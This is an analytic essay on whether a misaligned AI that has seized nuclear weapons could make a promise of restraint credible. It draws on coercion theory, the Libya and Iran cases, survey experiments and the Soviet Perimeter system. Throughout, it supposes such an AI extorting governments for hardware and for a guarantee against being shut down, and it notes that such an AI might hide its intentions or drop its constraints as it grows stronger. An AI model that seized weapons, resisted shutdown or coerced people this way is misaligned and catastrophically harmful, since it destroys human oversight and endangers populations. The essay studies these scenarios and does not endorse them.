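# Whether an AI could make nuclear restraint credible through verifiable self-binding

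## The problem of believing an AI's promise of nuclear restraint

Coercion means using a threat of harm to make someone act or refrain from acting. Economists and political scientists have studied it mainly between states, often with nuclear weapons in mind, but their theory also applies to a case that has never occurred. Suppose that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people it deals with, gains control of nuclear weapons and demands something from a government, such as computing hardware or a guarantee that nobody will switch it off. It threatens a strike if the government refuses and promises nuclear restraint if the government complies, meaning that it will not use the weapons as long as the stated conditions hold.

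The government has to judge both whether the AI would strike if refused and whether it would hold back if it got what it asked for. An AI's promise of restraint might be easier to believe than a dictator's, because people can inspect code more directly than they can a dictator's intentions. No study seems to have examined this exact case. Researchers have studied coercive bargaining, the causes of war and commitment between AI systems, but applying any of their results to a nuclear-armed AI is an inference.

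### Threats, assurances and self-binding

A threat alone gives its target no reason to obey, because someone who expects to die either way gains nothing by complying. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a threat therefore needs a "corresponding assurance", the coercer's promise not to inflict the threatened harm if the target complies.

A coercer never has to carry out a threat that works, but it has to keep its promise of restraint after the threat has worked, when the target may have nothing left to withhold. According to *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a forum summary of Schelling's 1960 book, someone who has kept four promises gives some reason to expect that he will keep a fifth, while four successful threats leave no evidence about whether he would have carried any of them out. Reputation should therefore help promises more than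 threats, but an AI making its first nuclear demand has no record of keeping nuclear promises, and a history of keeping small promises is weak evidence when the stakes are this high.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. Both would gladly agree to a release in exchange for the prisoner's silence, but they may search desperately for a way to hold him to that promise once he is free. A government facing a nuclear-armed AI could be in much the same position. Even if the AI sincerely intends restraint and the government is willing to give something in return, no statement from the AI would be enough to make its promise credible.

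One way to make a promise credible is self-binding, in which an agent removes or limits its own future options so that it cannot or will not break the promise. Schelling illustrated this with a man who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little. But if he makes an irrevocable and enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, the claim becomes true, and he need only show the seller the bet. Schelling also noted that the seller can find the third party and offer him a modest sum to cancel the bet. A commitment therefore lasts only while nobody who can undo it has a reason to. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* makes the related point that commitments would be worthless if a declaration could undo them. This is an obvious worry with software, because whoever can write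 a constraint can often change it.

Schelling also observed that people cannot always see whether a promise has been kept, as when a voter sells his vote in a secret election. Nuclear restraint poses a similar problem, because a day without a strike is consistent with both an AI that cannot strike and one that is waiting for a better moment. A government therefore learns little from the absence of a strike and has to look for evidence about the constraint itself.

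The threat is also hard to make believable. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop someone from starting something, from "compellence", which aims to make him do something. An AI that demands hardware is attempting compellence, so it has to commit itself to moving first. Schelling doubted that anyone could do this by holding up a large bomb and threatening to throw it, because nobody would believe the threat until the bomb was in the air, when it would be practically too late to prevent the damage. An AI might try to make its threat more believable by making a strike harder to call off, but this could make its assurance less believable (the assurance dilemma).

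A coercer may have to commit itself both to carry out its threat if the other side refuses and to hold back if the other side complies. In one of the two-player games at the end of Schelling's essay, a player gets his way only by committing himself to answer each of the other player's choices with the opposite of what he would otherwise do. An AI would be in this position if it had nothing to gain from striking a government that had refused its demand, but something to gain, such as the removal of a rival, from striking one that had complied. If the AI would prefer restraint after compliance anyway, it only has to prove that preference.

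### The target's decision rule

Let L be the government's loss from a strike and c the cost of conceding. Let p be the chance of a strike after refusal and q the chance of a strike after compliance, both as the government estimates them. Refusing has an expected loss of pL. Complying costs c for certain and leaves an expected loss of qL. Complying is better only if c + qL is smaller than pL, which is to say only if

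(p − q)L > c

Suppose L = 100, c = 20 and p = 0.4. The government's expected loss is then 40 if it refuses and 20 + 100q if it complies, so it should comply only if q is below 0.2. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected loss from complying rises from 30 to 50, and the government should refuse instead of complying, even though it believes the threat as much as before.

A bigger weapon does not make up for a bad assurance. If L doubles to 200, the limit on q rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and as L grows further the limit approaches p but never reaches it. When q equals p, paying gains the government nothing, however terrible the strike would be.

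Verification means checks by which another party establishes that a claimed limit exists and holds. It matters because it can lower q. A government whose q falls from 0.3 to 0.1 after convincing checks moves from refusal to compliance, even though the threat is unchanged. Strictly, the checks change only the government's estimate. A real constraint that the government cannot check leaves that estimate unchanged, and a sham constraint that passes the checks lowers it while the danger remains.

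The rule assumes that the government cares only about expected loss, and it counts only one demand. If the AI made a second demand of the same size, the two concessions would bring a total loss of 40, and complying would be no better than refusing even with q at zero. So the government needs an assurance about further demands as well as about strikes. It might also refuse to avoid setting a precedent, because an AI that can prove its restraint can coerce more effectively than one that cannot. A low q is therefore necessary for compliance to make sense, but it may not be enough.

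### Why a bargain that suits both sides can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) tried to explain why wars happen even though they are costly, which means there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In his example, two parties are dividing $100, and they can instead fight, at a cost of $20 each, for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. In the general form of this bargaining model of war, w is side A's chance of winning, and a and b are the costs of war to sides A and B as shares of the prize. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer any division that gives A between w − a and w + b to war.

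Fearon gave two main explanations for why wars still happen. The first is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. If each party in the $100 example is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. They could in principle share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength. The second is the commitment problem, in which both sides would be better off with a bargain than with war, but at least one would have reason to break it. Fearon also allowed that some prizes might be impossible to divide, though he found this explanation less convincing, and Powell (2006) later argued that such cases are commitment problems too.

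Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers a quiet life to a gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The usual remedy in game theory is repetition, where each side cooperates as long as the other does, but it fails here because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly may not survive to the next round. A promise of nuclear restraint looks similar when a strike could destroy the target government's ability to retaliate.

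In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applied the bargaining model to AI. He restricted the argument to systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and vastly stronger ones would not need to bargain. He argued that information failures, missing focal points and power shifts would be unusually strong causes of war with systems in that range.

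Information failures arise because an AI's capabilities are hard to measure. Goldstein noted that there is no obvious way to convert a multiple-choice benchmark score into odds of victory, and no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. AI systems are also opaque and can behave unexpectedly in new surroundings. Goldstein also expected humans to be overconfident, because people who think of AI as a docile tool may not see it as a party to bargain with. In terms of the decision rule, this is uncertainty about p as well as q.

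A focal point is a conspicuous line that each side expects the other to respect without any formal agreement, such as a shoreline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein illustrated its role with a simple game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back. Among states, the long-standing presumption against using nuclear weapons creates that expectation.

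Goldstein doubted that it would carry over, because such lines tend to need symmetry. An AI may have no cities or civilians to lose, and nuclear weapons may be no worse for it than other weapons. But he also observed that data centres may stand inside human cities. An AI that depends on those data centres has a selfish reason to spare the cities. That reason would weaken if the AI moved its hardware, so a government could hardly base a long-term concession on it.

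Power shifts, which are changes over time in each side's chance of prevailing in a conflict, undermine promises the most. Goldstein expected AI systems to grow stronger as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps even faster if the systems come to improve themselves. A deal may therefore suit both sides now, but the AI may prefer to break it once it is stronger.

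A two-round example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Each round has a prize of 100, and war destroys a fifth of whatever the winner takes. The winner of a war in Round 1 also takes the Round 2 prize. Humanity has a 0.75 chance of winning a war in Round 1 but only a 0.2 chance in Round 2. Fighting in Round 1 is worth 0.75 × 160 = 120 to humanity and 0.25 × 160 = 40 to the AI. If both keep the peace in Round 1, the AI can use its new strength in Round 2 to limit humanity's share to what humanity could then expect from a war, 0.2 × 80 = 16. Even if the AI gives humanity the entire first prize, humanity ends with 116, less than the 120 it expects from attacking in Round 1.

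| Outcome | Humanity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War in Round 1 | 120 | 40 |
| Humanity takes all of Round 1, then the AI presses its advantage | 116 | 84 |
| A 70–30 split in both rounds, which the AI honours | 140 | 60 |

Both sides prefer the last row to war. But in Round 2 the AI would have to accept 30, when a war would be worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 to it. Humanity can work this out beforehand, so it attacks. The simplest case for verifiable self-binding is that both sides would be better off if the AI could bind itself in Round 1 to honour the split in Round 2, and prove that it had done so.

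Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are an AI's freedom to improve itself and an off-switch, where any compromise leaves one side stronger than before. Similarly, if a government meets a nuclear-armed AI's demand for computing hardware, the AI then has less to lose by breaking its word. Goldstein's argument is theoretical and assumes that AI systems would act as a party with definite aims. The remedies he proposed include better measurement of AI capabilities, caps on their growth and political rights for AI systems, but none involves the AI binding itself.

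### What an AI might add to the power to commit

Three features of AI could in principle make its promises easier to believe than a human ruler's. First, another party might be able to read the code an AI runs on. Second, an AI could commit to conduct that depends on what another party's program will do, which game theorists study as program equilibrium. Third, developers can train constraints into a model, and outsiders can then audit those constraints by testing the model's behaviour or examining its internals.

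*Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, which Leskelä wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how AI systems might surpass humans at making credible commitments. She defined commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others the same picture of its future behaviour that it has itself. The most direct route is transparency, where agents read each other's source code or let a trusted third party read it. Early writers on AI safety could imagine this because they expected AI to have a compact and elegant design. Leskelä thought it was a poor fit for systems produced by large-scale training, which may be as opaque as brains. Advanced AI systems might later redesign themselves to be readable, but she warned that a reader would still struggle to rule out that the agent had secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand.

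If agents cannot read each other, they might jointly build a much more capable arbitrator to judge their honesty. Leskelä questioned whether this was feasible and how many resources it would take, pointing out that researchers still cannot fully explain the nervous system of a roundworm with 302 neurons. A network of trust would take fewer resources. If A trusts B and B trusts C, then A and C can deal through B. But this depends on existing links of trust, and a government facing a hostile AI may have none.

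Her remaining options are more familiar from human affairs. An automatic device can be simple enough for outsiders to understand, but it is inflexible, and an intelligent agent may have arranged its surroundings so that it can defect anyway. An agent can appoint a delegate with different incentives, as a firm does with a manager, but the delegate may be just as opaque as the agent. Reputation helps when dealings repeat, but an agent with long-range plans has reason to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever it intends to do later, a limit that Fearon's gunslingers also face.

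Leskelä discussed AI systems that deal with one another, and wrote in a footnote that she had little to say about commitments to humans. Applying her doubts to governments is an inference, and one of them is probably stronger there. She thought differences in competence would make intentions easier to hide, and a government might be much less competent than the AI whose intentions it was trying to read.

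She also concludes, more encouragingly, that cooperative commitments may be easier to verify than threats, except where a crude automatic device can make the threat. Verification takes work from both sides, and a target has strong reason to help check a promise that benefits it but little reason to help an extortionist prove that his threat is real. For a nuclear-armed AI, this would mean that the government would want to help verify its assurance, which is the part coercers usually find hard.

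### What a government would have to establish

A government would need to know what the constraint says before lowering q because of such a promise. Schelling advised that a threat should be tied to visible acts and leave little room for discretion, since any loophole the other side can see weakens it. The same advice applies to a promise of restraint. A rule against "unprovoked" launches would give little assurance if the AI decides what counts as provocation.

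It would also have to show that the constraint governs the AI's behaviour, since a readable rule in a file proves nothing if the system acts on something else. The constraint would have to bind every copy of the AI that could order a strike and cover every weapon within its reach, because one free copy with one warhead is enough to break the promise. Finally, the constraint would have to last. The two-round example depends entirely on this, because an AI that can drop its constraint once it has grown stronger has given no assurance about the period that matters most.

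A failure on any of the four undoes the rest, and the earlier numbers show roughly how confident a government must be of each. Suppose that the four are independent, that an AI which meets all of them never strikes after compliance, and that an AI which fails any of them strikes as readily after compliance as after refusal, with p = 0.4. A government that is 90 per cent sure of each is only about 66 per cent sure of all four. Its q is then 0.34 × 0.4, or about 0.14, which is low enough for it to comply. At 80 per cent for each, q is about 0.24 and the government should refuse. The break-even point is about 84 per cent for each.

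## Promises made by states after coercion in Libya and Iran

Libya and Iran both made concessions to a coercer strong enough to keep punishing them afterwards. Their fears and the outcome of the promises they accepted provide a standard for judging an AI's ability to bind itself, which matters only if it gives a government better reason to believe a promise than those two countries had.

Coercers also have a poor record. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion by the Brown University political scientist Reid Pauly, collects estimates that US threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts. If believable threats were enough, the country with the strongest armed forces ought to do better. The assurance is often missing, as Pauly argued in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) and at greater length in *The Art of Coercion*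 (2025).

### Why coercers punish targets that comply

In Pauly's assurance dilemma, a coercer makes its threat believable by massing troops, recruiting allies or winning over its legislature. But this added strength also leaves the coercer freer to punish a target that has complied, and the allies and legislators gain a say in whether the punishment stops. Seeing this, the target raises its estimate of q, the chance of punishment after compliance, and may defy a threat that it fully believes.

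Pauly gave several reasons why a coercer might punish a target even after it complies. Many theorists had assumed that assurances against this are automatically credible, because punishment is a burden that a coercer has no reason to bear once it has got its way. But the coercer may never have meant to bargain. In March 2003 the United States gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq, while President Bush privately held that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. A coercer may also want to make an example of the target. In 1975 Henry Kissinger urged air strikes on Cambodia even after it released the American crew it had seized.

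A coercer that sincerely promises to spare a compliant target may still fail to do so. If it uses the same punishment to enforce several demands, conceding one of them brings no relief. South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they signed. A coercer can also lose control of its allies. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of a British fort in North America, but his Native allies, who had fought for plunder and rejected the terms, attacked the retreating column. Even an honest coercer can be wrong about what it will do next, because a target that confesses to a secret weapons programme may reveal something that makes the coercer angrier or more ambitious.

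Pauly's remedies follow from these problems. A coercer can attach a separate punishment to each demand, keep potential spoilers out of the bargaining, and show the target how much it already knows. It does not need to remove all of the target's doubt about being punished even if it complies. Pauly describes concession as a gamble and thinks targets accept more of this risk when the threatened harm is worse, which agrees with the decision rule. He also thinks they worry first about being punished right after they comply, so the two sides can reach a bargain even if the target doubts it will last.

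Pauly counts at least 21 times that states have used threats against nuclear programmes, and 15 in which they won some concession, including partial and temporary ones. He does not treat the total as evidence for his theory. It is also impossible to tell from these cases how often coercers would break their word if everyone trusted them, because targets that expect betrayal tend not to concede.

### Libya

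Libya began seeking a nuclear weapon in 1970, soon after Muammar Gaddafi took power. Gaddafi took US threats seriously from 1986, when American aircraft bombed one of his homes. But he also believed that the United States wanted to remove him, and Pauly thinks he was right. No concession on weapons could have satisfied that aim.

In 1998 the United States and Britain separated their dispute with Muammar Gaddafi over the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, from their dispute over weapons of mass destruction. They offered to lift United Nations sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing, while the United States kept its own sanctions in place over the weapons. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999 and the UN suspended its sanctions, but Libya continued its nuclear programme. Gaddafi found American threats more believable after the attacks of 11 September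 2001, yet within months Libya paid the black-market network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan at least $100 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium.

Secret talks about the weapons began in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Gaddafi feared that a confession would give his enemies a case for war. In October American and British agents seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya and told his officials privately. Inspectors arrived within two weeks. In November the negotiators presented a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of the Libyan programme, and in December the Libyans gave up their warhead designs. Confessing had become less dangerous because the other side already knew so much. The negotiators also hid the talks from Israel and from American officials who might have wrecked them.

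When American troops captured Saddam Hussein in mid-December, Gaddafi balked at the news. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, spent half an hour on the telephone reassuring him before Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up the programme. US politicians later claimed that Saddam's downfall had frightened Gaddafi into disarming. In the decision rule, Saddam's capture probably raised both p (the chance of punishment after refusal) and q (the chance of punishment after compliance). If both rise by the same amount, the case for complying is no stronger than before.

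Pauly's evidence is stronger on timing than on motive. Few Libyan records are available, so he relies heavily on the recollections of American and British officials, who may be inclined to view their own diplomacy favorably. He also accepts that the invasion of Iraq made Gaddafi more willing to take a risk.

Gaddafi got little in writing. Bush said publicly that leaders who gave up such weapons would find "an open path to better relations", and Blair told Gaddafi that both governments would respond positively. Only Britain gave a written security promise, in a 2006 joint letter in which each country pledged not to use force against the other's territorial integrity or political independence. Inspectors could examine Libya's equipment, and by September 2004 everything from the Khan network had left the country. Libya could observe whether sanctions ended and diplomatic relations resumed, but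 it had no way to verify what a later American or British government would do.

In 2011 both countries intervened in Libya's civil war and helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. Memoirs by participants in the White House debates suggest that the 2003 bargain hardly came up. President Obama and his advisers were discussing how to prevent a massacre, and only a few younger staff members worried about the lesson that countries such as Iran might draw. Pauly counts the intervention as a broken assurance, though nobody seems to have decided to break the promise.

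### Iran

Pauly acknowledges that the assurance dilemma cannot explain Iran's first concessions. In 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, Iran suspended uranium enrichment and secretly halted an organised project to build five warheads, although the Bush administration had offered no assurance. A frightening threat seems to have been enough to get at least a partial concession. But Iran secretly continued some of its weapons research, as one might expect of a government that had given way without trusting anyone.

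France, Germany and Britain then negotiated with Iran while the United States stayed away. A deal with the Europeans would have left the United States, the strongest coercer, free to punish Iran. Iran's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, complained that cooperation had brought only more pressure. The talks failed in 2005. When the United States joined a new offer the next year, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said, "Security assurances are not on the table." Iran rejected the offer.

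In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. Its leaders had watched Gaddafi fall four years earlier, and the supreme leader complained that the United States had a reputation for breaking commitments. Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes how the Obama administration worked around this distrust. It separated the nuclear demands and sanctions from its disputes with Iran over missiles and foreign policy, secured legislation that limited Congress's power over sanctions relief, and publicly discouraged Israel from attacking. Iran entered negotiations only after the threat of an Israeli strike had receded, which counts against the view that the strongest threat produces the best bargain. New leaders in both countries and the benefits offered to Iran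 also helped, though Pauly considers them insufficient explanations.

Inspectors could check Iran's compliance with the 2015 agreement. Iran could check that sanctions had been lifted, but not that they would stay lifted. In 2018 the Trump administration left the agreement and reimposed sanctions, hoping for larger concessions. Pauly argues that the renewed sanctions hurt Iran as much as those before the agreement, so weaker pressure cannot explain why it refused to make new concessions. The withdrawal had made American assurances even harder to believe. The list of cases in his 2025 book still recorded no new Iranian concession.

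A smaller deal in 2023 failed even though it had an intermediary. Iran agreed to free five American detainees, and the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue, with Qatar overseeing its release. The detainees went home and the money reached Qatar. Before Iran had used any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. The bet made by Schelling's house buyer had the same weakness, because the third party could be persuaded to cancel it.

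### An experiment on power and restraint

Case studies cannot easily separate the effect of a coercer's power from that of its past behaviour. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tried to separate them with a survey experiment. They argued that power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so, because a strong state that gets its way now can more easily demand more later. To offset this, a strong state needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping the bargains it won through coercion and making no further demands of those who complied.

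In a March 2018 survey, a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans were asked to imagine advising the president in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands. China threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses, which experts in the scenario take to mean harassing American forces nearby. China also says it looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over.

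The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region. They also varied whether China had kept to a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over another island chain or pressed Vietnam to renegotiate. Respondents chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. They also rated how likely China was to carry out its threat after a refusal and to challenge American forces even after a concession, both on five-point scales. The table gives the average effects in scale points, adjusted for age, party and other characteristics.

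| What respondents read | Belief in the threat | Belief in the assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| China kept its earlier bargain | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.35 | −0.25 |

A record of restraint made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat. As predicted, greater power made the threat more believable and the assurance less believable, which is the trade-off behind the assurance dilemma. But the effect on the threat was about twice as large, so a stronger China met less resistance overall. Cebul and colleagues suggest that more power might instead increase resistance when a threat is already highly believable, because it can then add little to the threat's credibility.

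The effects were modest. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "as likely as not", respondents rated the assurance 1.72 on average if China had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate and 2.06 if it had kept the agreement. Keeping one agreement therefore moved the average from mild disbelief to uncertainty.

The respondents were also ordinary citizens, and none faced a nuclear threat. As a rough stand-in for officials, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix*, separately analyzed the 296 college-educated respondents over 40. A record of restraint reduced this group's willingness to resist by 0.38 points, more than in the full sample. China's power no longer had a statistically clear effect, though this may be largely because the sample was smaller.

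### What carries over to an AI

All of this evidence concerns states, so applying it to an AI is an inference. An AI's clearest advantage would be continuity. Bush and Blair made the promises to Gaddafi, and their successors went to war against him. Obama's administration reached the agreement with Iran, and Trump's left it. An AI has no elections or legislature, and it need not lose sight of an old promise during a new crisis. If its constraint stayed the same for twenty years, its promise could outlast any that an American president can make. But retraining or self-modification could change an AI's aims more thoroughly than an election changes a country's.

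An AI could also offer verification that neither Libya nor Iran had. In both cases the coercers inspected the target, while the target had to trust the coercers' future conduct. If the coercer were a nuclear-armed AI, it could open its own constraints to inspection. That could address the coercers' side of the bargain, which failed in 2011 and 2018, though neither case is evidence of how much such inspection would help.

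Some of the other problems Pauly identifies would remain. The AI would have the same arsenal behind every demand it made. If the government complied, the AI would also learn how much it was feared, and an AI that had meant to stop at one demand might then decide to make more. To rule this out, the constraint would have to govern what the AI does whatever it later learns, because a truthful report of its present intentions would not cover a later change of mind.

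Pauly also argues that assurances are easier to believe between equals, because each side can punish the other for breaking its word. He thinks that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American pledge not to invade Cuba mattered more to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, than the secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev had nuclear forces he could use to retaliate if the United States broke its word. A government might have far fewer ways to punish an AI that has no cities or population to lose.

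An AI would also start without a reputation for restraint. Ransomware attacks give some idea of how people respond to a coercer they know nothing about. In May 2017 hackers linked to North Korea used a virus called WannaCry to encrypt files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. After a week only 300 had paid, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. Many victims doubted that paying would bring their files back, and the hackers did make little effort to restore them. But some victims presumably didn't pay because they had backups or their files were worth less than the ransom. Victims who cannot do without their data, such as hospitals, are more likely to pay, and a government facing a nuclear strike might resemble them more than the typical WannaCry victim.

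An AI that used a limited nuclear strike to prove its resolve would probably damage any reputation for restraint it had. The damage is not inevitable, because a reputation for restraint comes from how a coercer treats those who comply. In principle, an AI could become known for both resolve and restraint by striking a government that refused its demands and sparing one that complied. But observers may not make that distinction. Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist Max Abrahms, who argued in 2013 that people infer extreme aims from extreme methods, and that states therefore doubt terrorists who promise to stop once they get what they want.

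The earlier figures show how this could work against the AI. Suppose a strike would mean a loss of 100 for the government and the concession a loss of 20. With p at 0.4 and q at 0.1, complying reduces the expected loss from a strike by 30, so the government should comply. If the limited strike raises p to 0.7 but also raises q to 0.55, complying reduces that loss by only 15, and the government should refuse. An AI that had never spared anyone would have little to keep q low.

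## Automated nuclear launch systems and the belief they create

Libya and Iran had to trust leaders who could change their minds or leave office. A machine that follows a fixed rule does neither, so it might seem to guarantee a promise better. Nobody seems to have built one to reassure an enemy. The nearest examples are systems designed to ensure that a nuclear strike happens, and they give some evidence of how people react when a machine takes over part of a leader's decision.

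In 1960 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a Doomsday Machine that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to hundreds of sensors would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), an extract from his book, also describes a more ambitious version, in which the United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, supply the computer with information about world affairs, and announce that any violation would set off the machine. Kahn expected the Soviets to race to build their own machine, and thought each side's code would probably begin by forbidding the other side's machine.

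Kahn meant all this as a caricature. According to a Hudson Institute paper, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine fails badly on control, because a single failure would kill everyone before a human could step in. Kahn thought most leaders would rather surrender or live with a large risk of surprise attack than buy one. He thought they would find a device aimed at their own population repugnant and that both superpowers were broadly content with the status quo, but these reasons might not apply to a misaligned AI.

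### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to an opinion article in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery Yarynich, the colonel who perfected the system.

According to published accounts, once someone had activated Perimeter, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the military leadership. If the link worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, since someone was presumably alive to give orders. If the link was down, it transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes an account in which this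 could have been a senior minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

On this account, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the launch decision to an officer in a bunker, who could still refuse. To predict whether the Soviet Union would retaliate, an enemy would have had to judge that officer as well as the machine.

The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret, which is odd if they meant it to frighten the Americans. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported that when the journalist Nicholas Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." In an extract in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson attributed the secrecy partly to habit and partly to fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. But he thought the more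 interesting reason was that the Soviets had built it "to deter themselves".

According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another source, Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter was supposed to stop an overeager leader from launching too early in a crisis. Leaders who fear that an attack will destroy their ability to retaliate have reason to launch at the first warning, even if it may be false. If they know that retaliation is guaranteed, they can wait.

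This is the closest Perimeter came to being a machine for nuclear restraint, but it was not self-binding, because Soviet leaders could still strike first and only had less reason to do so. An AI that feared a surprise attack might also be less likely to launch in a panic if it knew its forces would survive. That would lower q, the government's estimate of the chance of a strike after compliance, only if the government knew about the arrangement and believed that fear was the AI's main reason to strike.

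Former Soviet officials interviewed by a Pentagon contractor disagreed about how automatic Perimeter was (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). General Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored a fully automatic trigger but halted its development because they considered it "too dangerous and unreliable". Several others said that the Soviets had deployed the trigger but would activate it only in a crisis.

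Viktor Surikov gave a third account in 1993, in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Viktor M Surikov*. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger and that his superiors had approved the design, but that Marshal Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of a general named Korobushin. The interviewer noted that Korobushin had revealed the system's existence to him months earlier. If insiders could not agree on whether the system could fire without a human, a foreign government would have had little chance of finding out during the Cold War.

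A government that knows of such a system may still refuse to be intimidated. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand during an online quarrel with President Trump. Trump answered by ordering two nuclear submarines into position, according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, considered this response useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion. But Medvedev's allusion on social media was very different from announcing that the system is on and will launch if a particular line is crossed.

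### Why a computer might make a threat believable

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines what might happen if a state announced that it had an automated nuclear launch system. Nuclear threats are hard to believe when the target can retaliate, because carrying them out could be suicidal. Even a strike on a country without nuclear weapons would do the attacker severe political and economic harm. The political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded from past cases that nuclear weapons are useful for little besides self-defence.

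Schwartz and Horowitz compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the car shows that he cannot swerve. Leaders have tried to commit themselves in a similar way by making threats in public, putting weapons on high alert or giving launch authority to junior commanders. But in each case a person still has to choose to launch, and might not. A computer would not hesitate unless someone programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

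People still have to build the system and switch it on, and they may be able to override it. Leaders generally dislike giving up so much control, which makes a claim to have done so harder to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader could support the claim by demonstrating the system, or by making statements that would damage the leader's reputation if they proved false.

The same reasoning could apply to a promise of restraint. A computer programmed never to launch while a condition holds would follow that rule even if a strike became advantageous, just as Reiter's computer would carry out its threat despite the consequences. But Schwartz and Horowitz tested only automated threats, so it is unknown whether people would find automated restraint equally convincing.

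### The experiments

Their three survey experiments used a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

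Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether they would support crossing it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO held back.

For Study 1, Schwartz and Horowitz recruited 800 UK citizens in September 2023 and randomly gave each one version. Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and the share who strongly opposed crossing the line from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it, perhaps because Britain has a treaty commitment to defend Estonia or because respondents thought Putin was bluffing.

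Automation also raised the perceived chance of accidental nuclear use by over 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to make people feel more threatened by Russia, more supportive of military spending and more opposed to nuclear disarmament, but found no significant effect on any of these. They thought this might be because any nuclear threat, automated or not, pushes these attitudes close to their limits.

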